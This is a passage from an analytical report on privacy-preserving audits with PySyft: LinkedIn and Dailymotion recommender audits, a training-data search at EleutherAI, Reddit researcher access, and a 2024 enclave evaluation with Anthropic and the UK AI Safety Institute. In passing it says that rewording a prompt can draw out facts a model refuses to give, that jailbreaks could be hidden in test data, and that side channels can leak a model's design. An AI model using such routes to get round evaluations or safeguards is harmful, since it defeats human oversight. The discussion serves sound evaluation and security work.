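These statements are compatible if the researchers sometimes wrote noise into their own programs, although Dailymotion did not require it. The software allowed this manual form of differential privacy, and the researchers could have submitted such a program to Dailymotion's staff for approval like any other.

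The account of manual approval is more credible for most of Dailymotion's results. It is specific to the platform and appears in a technical report with four named authors, while the portfolio entry reads largely as a description of how PySyft was meant to work everywhere. Beers and Toner describe the Dailymotion procedure step by step and mention review but no noise. OpenDP describes a requirement to add noise only in connection with LinkedIn. It remains unclear whether noise was added to the concentration figures. This can't be determined from the published numbers alone, because differential privacy is a property of the program that produced them.

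If that reading is right, no mathematical guarantee supports the entry's claim that information about individuals "could not be leaked" in the Dailymotion audit, where privacy depended on the judgement of the staff who read the code. The claim is too strong even for LinkedIn, since a noisy answer still reveals a little about individuals.

### Suggestive videos

The Dailymotion audit tested whether the platform's algorithms promoted suggestive videos at different rates. Algorithm A, the main one, handled 77% of the traffic and recommended videos across the whole range of suggestiveness scores. Algorithms B and C recommended only videos that scored below 0.5. Wagh and colleagues take this cut-off as a sign that Dailymotion deliberately kept suggestive material away from B and C, perhaps to reassure advertisers or comply with regulations.

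That is a reasonable guess, but the log can't confirm it, because it records only the recommendations and not the reasons for them. B and C might have served parts of the site where suggestive videos were already rare, such as a news or sport section. An employee could have answered the question, and a researcher with access to the system's design could have looked for the rule.

Beers and Toner draw a more reassuring conclusion from the same project, that Dailymotion's algorithms "do not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive content". This is consistent with the finding about Algorithm A, because an algorithm can recommend suggestive videos without amplifying them. Amplification means that a type of video gets a larger share of the recommendations than some baseline. For example, if 5% of the available videos are highly suggestive and they receive 5% of the recommendations, the algorithm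 has not amplified them. Neither Beers and Toner nor Wagh and colleagues give the baseline or the rates, so readers cannot check the conclusion.

The choice of baseline could change the result, since suggestive videos might look neglected compared with the whole catalogue but favoured compared with what people search for. Dailymotion's own rules also affect which videos reach the log. It tells users that its recommendation systems leave out videos to which it has restricted access as sensitive content. If it applied this rule in 2023, the most extreme videos never entered the log. Algorithm A still recommended videos with high scores, so a high score alone cannot have triggered a restriction.

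Dailymotion designed the score, and the accounts do not mention any check on how well it matches what viewers would call suggestive. The score also combines violence and sex into a single number, so a street fight and a swimwear shoot could score the same. A finding that holds for the combined score might not hold for either kind of content separately.

Even so, this is the best argument from the audit for giving auditors access to internal data. An outsider could have collected recommendations from Dailymotion's public pages, but they would not have known which algorithm produced each one or what score the company had given each video.

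### Measuring concentration

The researchers also measured how evenly each platform spread its recommendations, using the Gini coefficient. Economists use it mostly to measure income inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything.

Suppose four videos receive 1, 1, 2 and 36 recommendations, a total of 40. The differences between each pair are 0, 1, 35, 1, 35 and 34, which add up to 106. Dividing this sum by the number of videos times the total, 4 × 40 = 160, gives a Gini coefficient of 0.66. If each video had received 10 recommendations, all the differences would be zero, and so would the coefficient.

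Wagh and colleagues report values for two LinkedIn algorithms and two of Dailymotion's three, and the share of recommendations that went to the top 10%. The last column is calculated from those shares.

| Algorithm | Gini coefficient | Share going to the top 10% | Lowest Gini possible with that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, AI ranker | 0.31 ± 0.02 | 25% | 0.15 |
| LinkedIn, traditional | 0.28 ± 0.02 | 23% | 0.13 |
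| Dailymotion, Algorithm A | 0.68 ± 0.03 | 75% | 0.65 |
| Dailymotion, Algorithm B | 0.44 ± 0.04 | 48% | 0.38 |

For a given top-tenth share, the Gini coefficient is lowest when recommendations are spread equally within the top tenth and equally within the rest. For Algorithm A, that minimum is 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65. The reported 0.68 is possible only if the other 90% of videos shared their recommendations almost equally, with a coefficient of about 0.13 or less among themselves. Even at 0.71, the top of the margin, the coefficient among those videos could not exceed about 0.27. This is odd for a video platform, where many videos usually get a handful of recommendations and a few get thousands. The researchers may have calculated the coefficient from grouped data, which hides the differences inside each group and makes the distribution look more equal.

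Wagh and colleagues do not explain what the margins represent, which matters for LinkedIn because its two algorithms differ by only 0.03. If the margins are standard errors, chance alone would often produce a gap about that large. If they are 95% confidence intervals, the gap is about twice its standard error, which is borderline evidence that the AI ranker concentrates attention more than the older algorithm did. Dailymotion's algorithms differ by 0.24, which is large in either case.

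The margins are too wide to come from noise that protects single records. If Algorithm A's share of the records matches its share of traffic, it accounts for roughly 7.7 million recommendations. Adding one more would change the coefficient by less than one part in a million, so the noise needed to hide one recommendation at an epsilon of 0.1 would be a few millionths. A margin of 0.03 is thousands of times larger. It could come from sampling, or from noise that protected much bigger units, such as all the recommendations of one video.

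### Can the two platforms be compared?

The partners wanted the software to support research across several platforms, and the audits came closest to that with the Gini coefficients. Wagh and colleagues call LinkedIn's distribution "more equitable" than Dailymotion's, and OpenMined presents the coefficients as a comparison of how fair the platforms' recommendations are.

A Gini coefficient depends on the units being compared, and the two audits may have used different ones. For Dailymotion, the researchers ranked videos. For LinkedIn, OpenMined writes that the algorithm distributed content more evenly "across users", which could mean the people who wrote the posts or the people who read them. Suppose that ten people each open their feeds ten times, and that one post appears at the top 91 times while nine others appear there once each. The coefficient across readers is 0, because everyone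 received ten top posts, but the coefficient across posts is 0.81.

Even if both analyses had ranked items of content, their logs would still have differed. LinkedIn's recorded only the post at the top of the feed in each session, while Dailymotion's covered recommendations in general. A log of recommendations also normally omits items that the algorithm never recommended, and including them can greatly change the result. If 1,000 videos receive equal numbers of recommendations, the coefficient is 0, but adding 9,000 videos that received none raises it to 0.9.

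LinkedIn builds a feed largely from a member's own connections and interests, so different people see different posts at the top, even if the algorithm favours certain posts. Dailymotion recommends from one catalogue for all its viewers, so a popular video can reach everyone. LinkedIn's lower coefficient may therefore reflect the kind of service it is. A concentrated distribution isn't necessarily unfair, since viewers may prefer the videos at the top.

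A sound comparison would require both platforms to count the same unit over the same period, with the same rule for items that nobody saw. The researchers could have run a single program on both logs only if the logs had shared a structure. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to commission independent audits, and these had a similar problem even though they involved no privacy software. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, found significant inconsistencies in the first round of audits of recommender systems, which arose because platforms and auditors had each developed their own definitions and methods.

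The comparisons within each platform are more reliable, because the algorithms in each pair drew on the same log. They still don't show that one algorithm caused more concentration than the other, since at Dailymotion algorithms A and B handled different material.

### Extremist content and radicalisation

None of the audit questions that OpenMined, Wagh and colleagues or Beers and Toner describe concerned extremist content or whether algorithms radicalise people. The Initiative was nonetheless created because of a terrorist attack. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025) gives the Initiative's aim as understanding the role of algorithms in radicalisation and developing ways to limit it. GPAI, which had called for a pilot of this kind, had also pursued its proposed study of recommendation systems through international initiatives against terrorist and violent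 extremist content.

The questions suited a first phase meant to test whether the software worked. LinkedIn and Dailymotion could approve a question about industries or suggestive videos with little risk of bad publicity. The suggestiveness score was the closest the audits came to harmful content, and it is a poor substitute for a measure of extremism. A calm speech urging viewers to join a violent movement might score close to zero because it contains neither violence nor sex.

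The logs would not have supported a study of radicalisation in any case. Such a study has to follow individuals over time to see whether people who watch ordinary political videos later receive more extreme ones, and whether they would have found these anyway. LinkedIn's log recorded one post per session, and the fields that Beers and Toner list for Dailymotion describe the videos. A study would also need someone to label the extremist videos, including those a platform had already removed or restricted.

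Privacy protection would be harder too, because the people of interest are few. If an algorithm had led 50 users from ordinary videos to extremist ones, a count of those users with an epsilon of 0.1 would carry an error of about 14, small enough to show that the number was not zero. But if the platform changed its algorithm and the number fell to 35, the researcher could not be confident that it had fallen, because the difference between two such counts carries an error of about 20. The platform would have to accept a larger epsilon, which would weaken protection for people whose viewing history could attract police attention.

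Even a complete history of recommendations would show only what people saw and clicked on, but radicalisation also involves what they came to believe and do. According to OpenMined, the technical report recommends studying more platforms and adding data sources to understand real-world effects.

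## Remote queries on a language model's training data and on Reddit

LinkedIn's and Dailymotion's logs were tables, and a researcher who knows a table's columns can write most queries without seeing its rows. Text is harder to search without reading it. In 2024 OpenMined tried remote queries on a collection of documents of the kind developers use to train language models. It also began working with Reddit, a site of user-run discussion forums, to give academics access to the site's data.

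### Why examine training data

Most outsiders can test a language model only by sending it prompts and reading the replies, which is known as black-box access. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model has learned dangerous facts about a virus. If the model refuses to answer, its training data may not have contained the facts, or its developer may have trained it to refuse. In the second case, a differently worded prompt might still elicit the facts, so a refusal is weak evidence that the model hasn't learned them.

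A search of the training data shows whether the model had the chance to learn the material. The developer can allow a search before training starts, when it can still remove documents. A search can also settle whether a benchmark's questions leaked into the training data, for which test scores give only indirect evidence. But it can't show how much the model learned from a document, or whether the model could work out the same facts from harmless ones, so an evaluator would also want to test the finished model.

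### The search at EleutherAI

EleutherAI and OpenMined worked together for several months on a demonstration of such a search. OpenMined's account, *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*, dated 31 October 2024, sets out the question of whether a language model's training had given it access to dangerous knowledge about particular biological agents, and whether an outsider could find out without reading the data.

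The partners chose mild stand-ins for dangerous pathogens: *Bacillus subtilis* (a soil bacterium common in laboratories), the influenza virus, and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which is harmless in most adults. EleutherAI hosted the dataset of more than 200,000 documents. It combined parts of two existing collections, Falcon-RefinedWeb (web pages) and OpenOrca (example questions and answers), with a private set from the UK AI Safety Institute that was rich in sensitive information about the three agents. Neither partner names a model trained on this dataset, which is far smaller than the data used to train a large language model. It therefore appears to be a substitute for real training data, assembled for the demonstration.

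Neither account names the evaluator, who followed the same steps as the researchers at LinkedIn and Dailymotion, from mock data to submitted code. The example code, OpenMined's *llm-training-data-eval* (2024), uses two servers instead of one. The outsider can log in to the "low side", which holds only mock data. The "high side" holds the private documents inside the developer's network, where no outsider can connect to it. An employee reviews the code, approves it and carries the results back to the low side. An outsider who breaks into the low side therefore finds only mock data, but the employee has to handle every exchange.

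OpenMined's post does not explain how the partners made the mock data. Mock data is less helpful for text than for tables, because a mock log of video views shows a researcher which columns to count, while a mock document shows only that the dataset contains documents. A researcher can use the mock document to check that a search program runs, but not that it will find a real paper on influenza.

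### What came back

The evaluator searched for one word at a time with a standard method called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). It scores a document highly if the word is common there but rare in the collection as a whole:

```
score = (uses of the word ÷ words in the document) × ln(all documents ÷ documents with the word)
```

If "subtilis" appears four times in a 500-word document and in only 20 of 200,000 documents, its score is 0.008 × ln(10,000), or about 0.074. A word that is just as frequent in the document but appears in 2,000 documents scores half as much, and a word found in every document scores zero.

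EleutherAI inspected the results and released only a summary to the evaluator. In the table, precision is the share of returned documents that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search returned. The last two columns are estimates calculated from the published figures, assuming 200,000 documents.

| Search word | Share of documents returned | Precision | Recall | Relevant documents found | Relevant documents missed |
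|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 0.01% | 0.79 | 0.79 | about 16 | about 4 |
| RSV | 0.03% | 0.11 | 0.60 | about 7 | about 4 |
| influenza | 0.03% | 0.21 | 0.57 | about 13 | about 10 |

These shares imply about 140 returned documents, but EleutherAI reports roughly 60. Both figures could be correct if the searches for RSV and influenza returned largely the same documents, or if the lower figure covers only one search.

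EleutherAI attributes the good result for "subtilis" to the term having fewer written variations. A search for "RSV" misses a paper that always spells out the virus's name, and may return pages that use the same letters for the Revised Standard Version of the Bible. Another likely reason is that EleutherAI measured precision against documents already known to be dangerous. A web page about flu vaccination that mentions influenza would then count as a false alarm, but few ordinary web pages mention *Bacillus subtilis*.

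The partners wanted only a yes or no on whether the data contained material on the agents. One confirmed document is enough for a yes, but how far a no can be trusted depends on the search's recall, and EleutherAI notes that large models can learn from just a few loosely related documents. If a search misses 40% of relevant documents and the misses are independent, it has a 40% chance of overlooking a single relevant document but only about a 1% chance of overlooking all of five. In practice misses cluster, and many of the documents that the searches missed were about products and reagents, so the method could wrongly clear a dataset whose only relevant pages came from suppliers' catalogues.

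### The difficulties

The partners could calculate recall in this demonstration because somebody had already identified the dangerous documents. In a real audit nobody would have a complete list, and an evaluator who got no matches couldn't tell whether the dataset was clean or the search was poor. EleutherAI concludes that evaluators must measure how well their method works before they run it remotely. They could test it on public web text mixed with known biology papers, although the result might not hold for a private collection with different contents.

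The evaluator also had to trust the host. EleutherAI lists proof that the agreed code ran on the promised data among the improvements still needed. Without it, a dishonest developer could remove the sensitive documents, run the search on what remained and truthfully report that it had found nothing. EleutherAI could also have altered the results when it inspected them for anything it did not want to disclose. An enclave, as in the trial with Anthropic, can prove which code ran, but someone must still check that the host loaded the complete dataset.

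Inspecting matches by hand would also become impractical at full scale. If a search returned 0.03% of a billion documents, the host would have 300,000 to check. It could release only the number of matches or confirm that some exist, but then the evaluator could not judge how many were false. EleutherAI suggests that a developer might release small samples for the evaluator to read, which would help with accuracy but disclose some of the data.

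Neither account gives the running time. A word search of 200,000 documents normally takes minutes on an ordinary computer, so preparation and software probably took most of the several months. The demonstration shows that the procedure works on text when the host helps design it and has little to lose. It provides no evidence that a company would allow the same search of a commercial training set, where a positive result could bring bad publicity or legal trouble.

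### Statistics agencies

National statistics agencies have a stronger reason to open their data to one another, because each gains from the others' records. xD (2024), an emerging technology team at the US Census Bureau, announced a working paper with Statistics Canada, Italy's statistics institute and a United Nations laboratory on using PySyft to join datasets that different agencies hold. Trade figures suit this well, since one country's recorded exports to another should match the other's recorded imports. The UK government's *National Statistics, Education and Transport* describes a trial of that comparison on OpenMined's network with the British, Dutch, Italian and Canadian agencies, which began with figures from Comtrade, the UN's trade statistics database. Because those figures are public, the trial put no confidential records at risk while testing whether large institutions could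 run a joint calculation across their servers. The American, Canadian and Italian agencies planned to move on to synthetic data based on private records.

### Reddit's programme for researchers

Reddit gets no data in return when academics study its forums. It used to let them collect posts fairly freely through its application programming interface (API), but it restricted that access in April 2023. Lofgren (2024) wrote in a letter to Reddit's chief executive that the change was aimed at large AI companies but had also limited researchers. Reddit kept a free tier and invited researchers to apply for more. According to a researcher's article in Fast Company Middle East, many had heard nothing six months later.

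On 9 May 2024 Reddit published a policy on the use of its public content. Companies would have to pay for data under individually negotiated terms, Axios' *Reddit CEO* (2024) reported. Reddit also opened a forum for researchers and named the nonprofit OpenMined as its partner in improving their access, according to ZDNET's *Why Reddit's new content policy is a big win for your privacy*. In *Announcing our Partnership with Reddit to Expand Privacy-Preserving Researcher Access*, OpenMined promised to help build secure environments for researchers' computations and cited its Christchurch Call work as a precedent. That suggested researchers would send code to the data, as they had at LinkedIn.

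The beta version soon had dozens of users. OpenMined's *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing!*, an undated post that apparently preceded the EleutherAI account, lists projects on political discussion, health information, recruitment for clinical trials and the detection of AI-generated text. It quotes two participants who praised the balance between privacy and access, but OpenMined chose the quotations, so they are weak evidence of the typical experience. OpenMined also planned for an outside review board from the research community to decide on requests for data.

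### What researchers received

In two published studies, researchers obtained the actual posts. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) examines how people use Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. Between April and July 2025, the researchers used the Reddit for Researchers API to collect posts and comments from forums about the service, and analysed 2,078 posts. The API provided data going back to each forum's creation, except for the most recent seven months.

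*Mind Your Ps and Qs* (2025) tested a tool that helps Reddit's volunteer moderators find and reward good contributions. For each of five moderators, the researchers copied 105 posts and their comments from a forum that person moderated. For the last three moderators, they used the researcher API, which disguised the age of users' accounts, so they filled in invented ages.

These protections differ from those of a remote query because the researchers could read, copy and keep the text, although Reddit disguised at least one field and delayed access. Anyone who pastes a sentence from a public post into a search engine may find its author, even if the account's age is disguised. The members' privacy therefore depended partly on the researchers' care. One forum was a small community of people who described themselves as addicted to chatbots, so Kieserman and colleagues merged its posts with others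 on the same subject to make its members harder to identify.

Remote queries would have protected those people better, but they would not have worked well for either study. Kieserman and colleagues wanted to understand what users wrote about their motives, and the moderators had to see posts to judge them. A program that returns only totals could have counted how often people mentioned addiction, but it would not have let them read the posts. There is also less reason to hide Reddit's data than LinkedIn's logs, since anyone can already read Reddit posts.

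Unlike the researcher API, the ordinary one apparently does not return complete search results. NetLab UFRJ's *Reddit*, an assessment of the ordinary API, reports that two searches for "brexit", identical except for the sorting order, returned different numbers of posts with only a small overlap. A researcher who relies on such a search cannot know what is missing. The researcher API, however, releases posts after a delay. If the same limit applied in 2024, posts from the week of the US presidential election in November would not have become available until June 2025. Lofgren had written in August that the election must not become the least studied of the social media era.

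### Whether the programme still runs

Bruns (2025), summarising Ari Stillman's October 2025 conference talk in *Ethical Approaches to Working with Reddit Data*, reported that the promised programme had "failed to materialise", but the two studies show that it existed and supplied data. Both accounts make sense if access never spread far beyond the beta group, because a researcher outside it would have seen little change since 2023.

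The latest dated use is Kieserman and colleagues' data collection, which ended in July 2025. It is unclear whether the programme was still running in late 2026, or how much of OpenMined's software Reddit ever deployed. An API that returns posts does not need PySyft, and neither study's account of its data collection describes researchers sending code to Reddit's servers. The secure computing environments that OpenMined promised may have remained a plan.

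Reddit decided whom to admit, which fields to disguise and how long to hold posts back. Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, asked it to give American researchers at least the access that EU law requires of the largest platforms. Reddit wasn't on the EU's list of those platforms, and Lofgren, whose party was in the minority, couldn't compel it to agree. PySyft would not have given her more leverage. Reddit had stalled researchers in 2023 by leaving their applications unanswered, and a platform can stall a remote query in the same way, because nothing runs until the owner installs a server, loads the data and approves the code.

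## The 2024 enclave trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute

On 30 October 2023, two days before the UK hosted the first global summit on AI safety, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced a partnership with OpenMined. The British government had created the Taskforce that summer to evaluate the most advanced AI models. Most of its 11 partners were to test models or advise on risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. OpenMined was to build technical infrastructure for safety research that governments and AI organisations could do together.

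In June several large AI companies had promised the government early and deeper access to their models, and the Taskforce was still working out that access with them. It had also just recruited Rumman Chowdhury, who had led the Twitter ethics team behind the company's work with OpenMined. The Taskforce's work then passed to the UK AI Safety Institute, which the prime minister had announced four days earlier. In 2024 staff from the institute and Anthropic tried OpenMined's software on a joint evaluation.

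### Why remote queries no longer sufficed

In the LinkedIn and Dailymotion audits, only the platforms had information to protect, but a government body that tests models for dangerous knowledge has secrets too. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), only governments can run national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. The institute planned to test how much models could help malicious people with biology, chemistry and cybercrime. It also considered building tools for securely prompting models with sensitive data.

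If the institute wants to know whether a model can help someone make a virus more dangerous, a useful test needs questions about the steps where amateurs usually fail, and those questions reveal which steps they are. In a remote query, the company's staff would see any questions written into the program, and questions supplied as a separate file would still end up on the company's machine. Mock data would not help, because it protects only the company's material.

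Sending the model to the institute would expose Anthropic's weights. Anthropic and the institute needed a computer that neither could look into, which a secure enclave provides.

Beers and Toner identify two gains over the Dailymotion arrangement. The evaluator could choose what to put into the model, instead of relying on records the owner already had, and could use a dataset that the owner never saw. Remote queries could also have let the evaluator choose inputs, since a program can contain prompts, but the owner would have seen those prompts, so the enclave was needed to keep them secret.

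Anthropic could not see the test questions, but it could read the evaluation code, so the institute could have hidden a clever way of getting past a model's safeguards only by putting it in the dataset.

### Three servers

Anthropic and the institute each ran a Datasite on its own Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines running applications managed by the open-source program Kubernetes. The clusters could be as small as two machines, with 8 processor cores and 16 GB of memory, because they stored material and handled requests but did not run the model.

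The model ran on a third server, an enclave on Microsoft's Azure cloud. AMD's SEV-SNP technology encrypted the main memory, and an NVIDIA H100 protected the model and the questions while processing them. The H100 was the first graphics processor to support this kind of protection, and the trial's report, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, says the feature was still in public beta. As far as they knew, nobody had yet used H100 enclaves for an AI evaluation between two organisations.

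Both sides used public material in place of anything secret. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, stood in for the institute's confidential tests. Each Datasite also held a mock version of its material. The table shows what each side could have seen if the material had been secret.

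| | Anthropic | UK AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Visible | Hidden |
| Biology questions | Hidden | Visible |
| Evaluation code and its policies | Visible | Visible |
| Model architecture | Visible | Visible |

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues write that neither party has to trust the cloud company or the holder of the cloud account, so either party could host the enclave itself. This depends on attestation, in which a separate service checks the hardware's signature. NVIDIA and Microsoft ran these services in the trial. Anyone can run one, but the parties have to trust whoever does. Because Microsoft also supplied the machine, the trial did not show that the arrangement works for a party that distrusts Microsoft.

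### The run, step by step

A researcher at either organisation could propose an evaluation. The researcher first looked at the mock model and the mock questions, to learn what the real ones could do and how a program should call them. The next step was to write the evaluation in Python. The trial's own code is not public, but a program for this kind of test can be as short as this:

```python
def evaluate(model, questions):
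    answers = []
    for question in questions:
        answers.append(model.generate(question))
    return answers
```

The program puts each question to the model and returns the list of answers. The trial covered only this step. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues reasoned that evaluators already had toolkits for the rest of the work, such as the institute's Inspect framework.

The researcher then submitted the code with policies on how and when the program could use the private material. Input policies govern what goes in, output policies govern what comes out, and runtime policies govern the conditions under which the program runs. For the program above, an input policy could tie `model` to one set of weights and `questions` to the five rows. Without it, somebody could run the approved program on a million prompts and collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model. An output policy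 could release the answers once, only to the institute. A runtime policy could require that the program run only in the enclave that both parties had checked.

Staff at both organisations independently reviewed the code, policies and settings. Anthropic's reviewers had to make sure that no weights could leave the enclave, for example through a final line of code that returned the model's parameters along with its answers. The institute's reviewers had to make sure that no questions could leave. A model's answer often repeats the question, so sending the answers to Anthropic would have exposed much of the test. In the trial, only the researcher who started the run received the results.

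The system checked the enclave's integrity automatically before each operation. Each party could also request the attestation and compare the values for each layer of software with the ones it expected. The reviewers then signed all the code that would run and gave their final approval, without having seen the other side's private material. A shared log recorded every action in the project, so either side could check what the other had done.

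Once both parties had approved, the researcher started the run. PySyft linked the enclave to the project, and the two Datasites sent the model and the questions into it through encrypted channels. The program ran on the H100, and the enclave returned the results to the researcher. Software that both parties had approved in advance then shut down the enclave and erased whatever remained.

Erasing everything protects both secrets but makes a disputed result harder to settle. If Anthropic had doubted a score, it could have checked the log but not the questions or answers. Both parties would have had to approve the run again and repeat it.

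### Approval by two parties

In the enclave trial, nothing ran unless both Anthropic and the institute agreed. The institute could therefore stop Anthropic from running any program on its questions other than the agreed one, a power the researchers at LinkedIn and Dailymotion lacked because they could only make requests. Anthropic could still reject an evaluation it disliked.

Beers and Toner report that the exercise concentrated on ensuring that each party received all the information it needed and could approve or refuse every computation. They conclude that a government body and an AI company can negotiate and enforce shared control of an evaluation. The trial supports this conclusion for two organisations that wanted it to succeed and had nothing to lose if it failed.

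OpenMined had already been thinking about how people handle joint approval. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a case study by a designer who had led work on OpenMined's PyGrid platform, describes interviews and workshops between 2021 and 2023 with AI companies, campaign groups, policy advisers and academics. The participants were keen on enclaves. But an enclave's certificates, which show that a machine is isolated and what it is running, do little to help two institutions understand what they are agreeing to.

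The designer therefore drew up prototypes for the people who had to decide. On one screen, each party could read the purpose and conditions of a proposed computation and vote on it. A chat window and a scale showing the current balance of opinion would help them reach agreement. On another screen, the evaluator could state the aim, list the software needed and test each step on mock data before submitting it. A simplified view showed non-technical staff what a request would do with their data and which approvals were still missing.

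These ideas informed the 2024 trial, according to the designer. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a shared project, a review stage and a log, but no voting screen, and the participants settled matters on a call. The designer concluded that most of the friction in testing and in discussions of pilots came from governing the collaboration and from unclear policies and security guarantees. Computing caused less friction, and the trial's timings are consistent with this.

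### Twenty-eight minutes

Creating and approving the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everybody involved on one call. The participants spent 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%, waiting for the material to reach the enclave, the program to run and the results to come back. They spent the rest writing, reading, checking and agreeing.

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues attribute the wait to unfinished software, which they say more engineering would fix. This is plausible for GPT-2. Even its largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, which take up about 3 GB at two bytes each. A connection of 10 gigabits per second would move them in under three seconds, so the transfer can't explain most of the 71 seconds unless the connection was much slower. Their report also cites a small speed loss for enclaves, but that figure comes from other researchers' tests, and the trial did not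 check it.

A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2,000 GB at two bytes per parameter and would need about 27 minutes to cross the same connection, as long as the participants spent on everything except waiting. A faster connection would shorten the transfer, and an owner could reduce the time per test by loading the model once for several evaluations. But the enclave in the trial shut down after every job, so each new evaluation would have required another transfer.

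Beers and Toner write that the evaluation took "under two hours" once the model and the dataset were in the enclave. The trial's report gives a total of 71 seconds for the transfer, the run and the delivery of results, so the part after the transfer must have been shorter still. The two accounts don't strictly conflict, but Beers and Toner may have been thinking of the whole meeting, including time to set up the connections, or of a slower rehearsal. Their only reference for the trial is its own report, which gives exact times and has authors from all three organisations, so 28 minutes for the session and about one minute for the run are the better figures.

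The 28-minute call was only part of the work. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues set out to assess how far the parties trusted the system, how much time and effort it took to use, and how long each organisation needed to get internal approval for the trial. They published the length of the call and some comments from participants, but no measure of trust and no figure for the approvals, which probably took far longer than half an hour. The partnership dates from October 2023, and OpenMined lists the trial's report under 12 December 2024, but how much of those 13 months was spent on approvals is unknown.

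The call was also quicker than an ordinary evaluation is likely to be, because everyone who had to approve something was present. The same review could take days if reviewers at two organisations had to wait for each other's answers. Anthropic's staff were also closely involved. The trial's report lists 33 authors, of whom 28 worked for OpenMined, four for Anthropic and one for the institute.

Negotiation may get faster with practice, because parties that approved a standard program once and then changed only the questions would have little left to review. Without a standard program, a hundred evaluations at the trial's pace would need about 45 hours of joint meetings. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues name this half-hour of negotiation as the main thing later research should avoid.

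### What the trial did not test

In 2026, OpenMined wrote that the trial gave useful feedback on the features needed to protect real material, but did not reach the central milestone of two organisations relying on an enclave to protect things they actually want to keep secret. A later trial on a proprietary Google DeepMind model reached that milestone.

Using public material also made the approvals easier. A leak of GPT-2 would not have harmed Anthropic, so nobody at the company had to decide whether the enclave was safe enough for its own weights. The same was true of the institute and its five rows. People who would normally object, such as a security chief answerable for a theft, had no reason to. The trial shows that both sides could operate the controls, but not how much either side trusted them.

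The trial also did not reach a realistic scale, since it used one H100 processor and five questions. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a model with a trillion parameters would need at least 25 of them for its weights alone, at two bytes per parameter. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues ask how such a cluster would schedule large jobs, how the parties would follow progress and how they would agree on who pays, issues that don't arise at the trial's scale.

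A cluster of enclaves also has a weakness that a single processor lacks. Its processors constantly exchange data as they run one model together. Encryption hides the contents, but an observer may still see when messages pass and how large they are. This pattern could suggest how the owner has divided the model among processors, and therefore something about the model's size and design. Attacks that use timing and other by-products instead of breaking the encryption are called side-channel attacks. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues list them as a problem that researchers have to solve.

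This makes it hard to accept Beers and Toner's conclusion that scaling up the setup will take significant engineering but "the foundational research challenges have already been addressed". The trial's report supports that conclusion for speed, which it describes as an engineering matter, but it treats side channels and the protection of a model's design as open questions.

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe no attempt to break the system. A run in which everybody follows the rules shows that the software works, but not that it would stop somebody who broke them. Because the trial used public material, both sides could have tested this without endangering anything. Anthropic's staff could have started the enclave with altered software to see whether the institute's check rejected it, and the institute could have hidden a line in its code that sent out part of the weights to see whether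 Anthropic's reviewers noticed. Testing the reviewers would have been especially informative, because attestation cannot catch what they miss.

The trial's report also gives no score for GPT-2. The test had five questions, so each answer was worth 20 percentage points and a score would have meant little.

### What the participants found awkward

For Anthropic's Datasite, the institute's Datasite and the enclave to communicate directly, one party had to request each connection and both had to approve it. Somebody then had to change the firewall, which blocks unwanted outside traffic, to let in traffic from the other party. This is an uncomfortable request for a company whose most valuable asset is a set of files on its own network, because an attacker who has broken into the partner's systems could use the same opening.

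OpenMined now lists the need to avoid "novel holes in a firewall" among the practical problems that academic work on privacy technology has largely overlooked. It says it discovered these problems through work with partners including Anthropic, Twitter and Reddit, but it doesn't link any of them to a specific project. The list also includes what happens when organisations update their software at different times. In the 2024 arrangement, three separately managed servers had to be compatible with one another. An update to the enclave would also have changed the software that both parties had checked, so they would have had to check it again.

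Participants also had to handle a lot of technical detail. Each side could verify the enclave by checking a value for every layer of software from the hardware upwards, and had to read the code to verify the evaluation. The trial put no limits on the code and allowed programs to import outside packages. This is convenient for the researcher, but a reviewer who approves five lines that import a large package also approves the thousands of lines inside it.

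The institute could see the model's architecture, meaning the number, size and arrangement of its layers. This was harmless with GPT-2, because OpenAI had published its design. With one of Anthropic's own models, it would have revealed confidential information even if the weights stayed hidden. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues hoped to solve this with deferred execution, in which the researcher's program records the operations to perform on the model and the machine that holds the model runs them later. They cited NNsight, a tool for studying the inner workings of models that run on remote computers. A researcher could then propose an evaluation through a limited interface without receiving the code that defines the model.

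The code that runs the model also handles the institute's questions. If the developer hides that code, the institute needs another way to be sure that the code doesn't copy the questions and send them out. This problem did not come up in the 2024 trial because each party reviewed all the code.

Participants on the call asked for an indicator like the lock icon in a web browser, which represents the result of the browser's certificate checks without displaying the certificates. The indicator would confirm the integrity of an enclave's result without making them read the underlying evidence.

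The comparison is a good one, but the browser's lock icon depends on work that users never see. Browser makers keep a list of organisations they trust to issue certificates, and remove those that misbehave. An equivalent for enclaves would need somebody to decide which versions of the software are acceptable, publish the expected values and withdraw them when researchers find a flaw. The lock also doesn't show that a website is honest, and an enclave icon would not replace a review of the evaluation code. By 2026 the enclave icon was still a long-run goal for Trask, Messing and colleagues, who reported that legal agreements and code review were delaying double-blind evaluations more than computing was.

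## How a double-blind evaluation works

In the 2024 trial, both organisations read all the code that ran in the enclave. A company that tested one of its best models this way would have to show the evaluator the program that runs the model, which contains much of what the company wants to hide. Trask, Messing and colleagues describe a scheme that removes this requirement, and the 2026 evaluations of Gemini used most of it.

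An enclave alone does not make an evaluation double-blind, because chip makers designed enclaves to protect a single customer from the company that runs the computer. The scheme extends that protection to two customers who distrust each other, and then to the case where one of them cannot read the code.

### Keeping the cloud operator out

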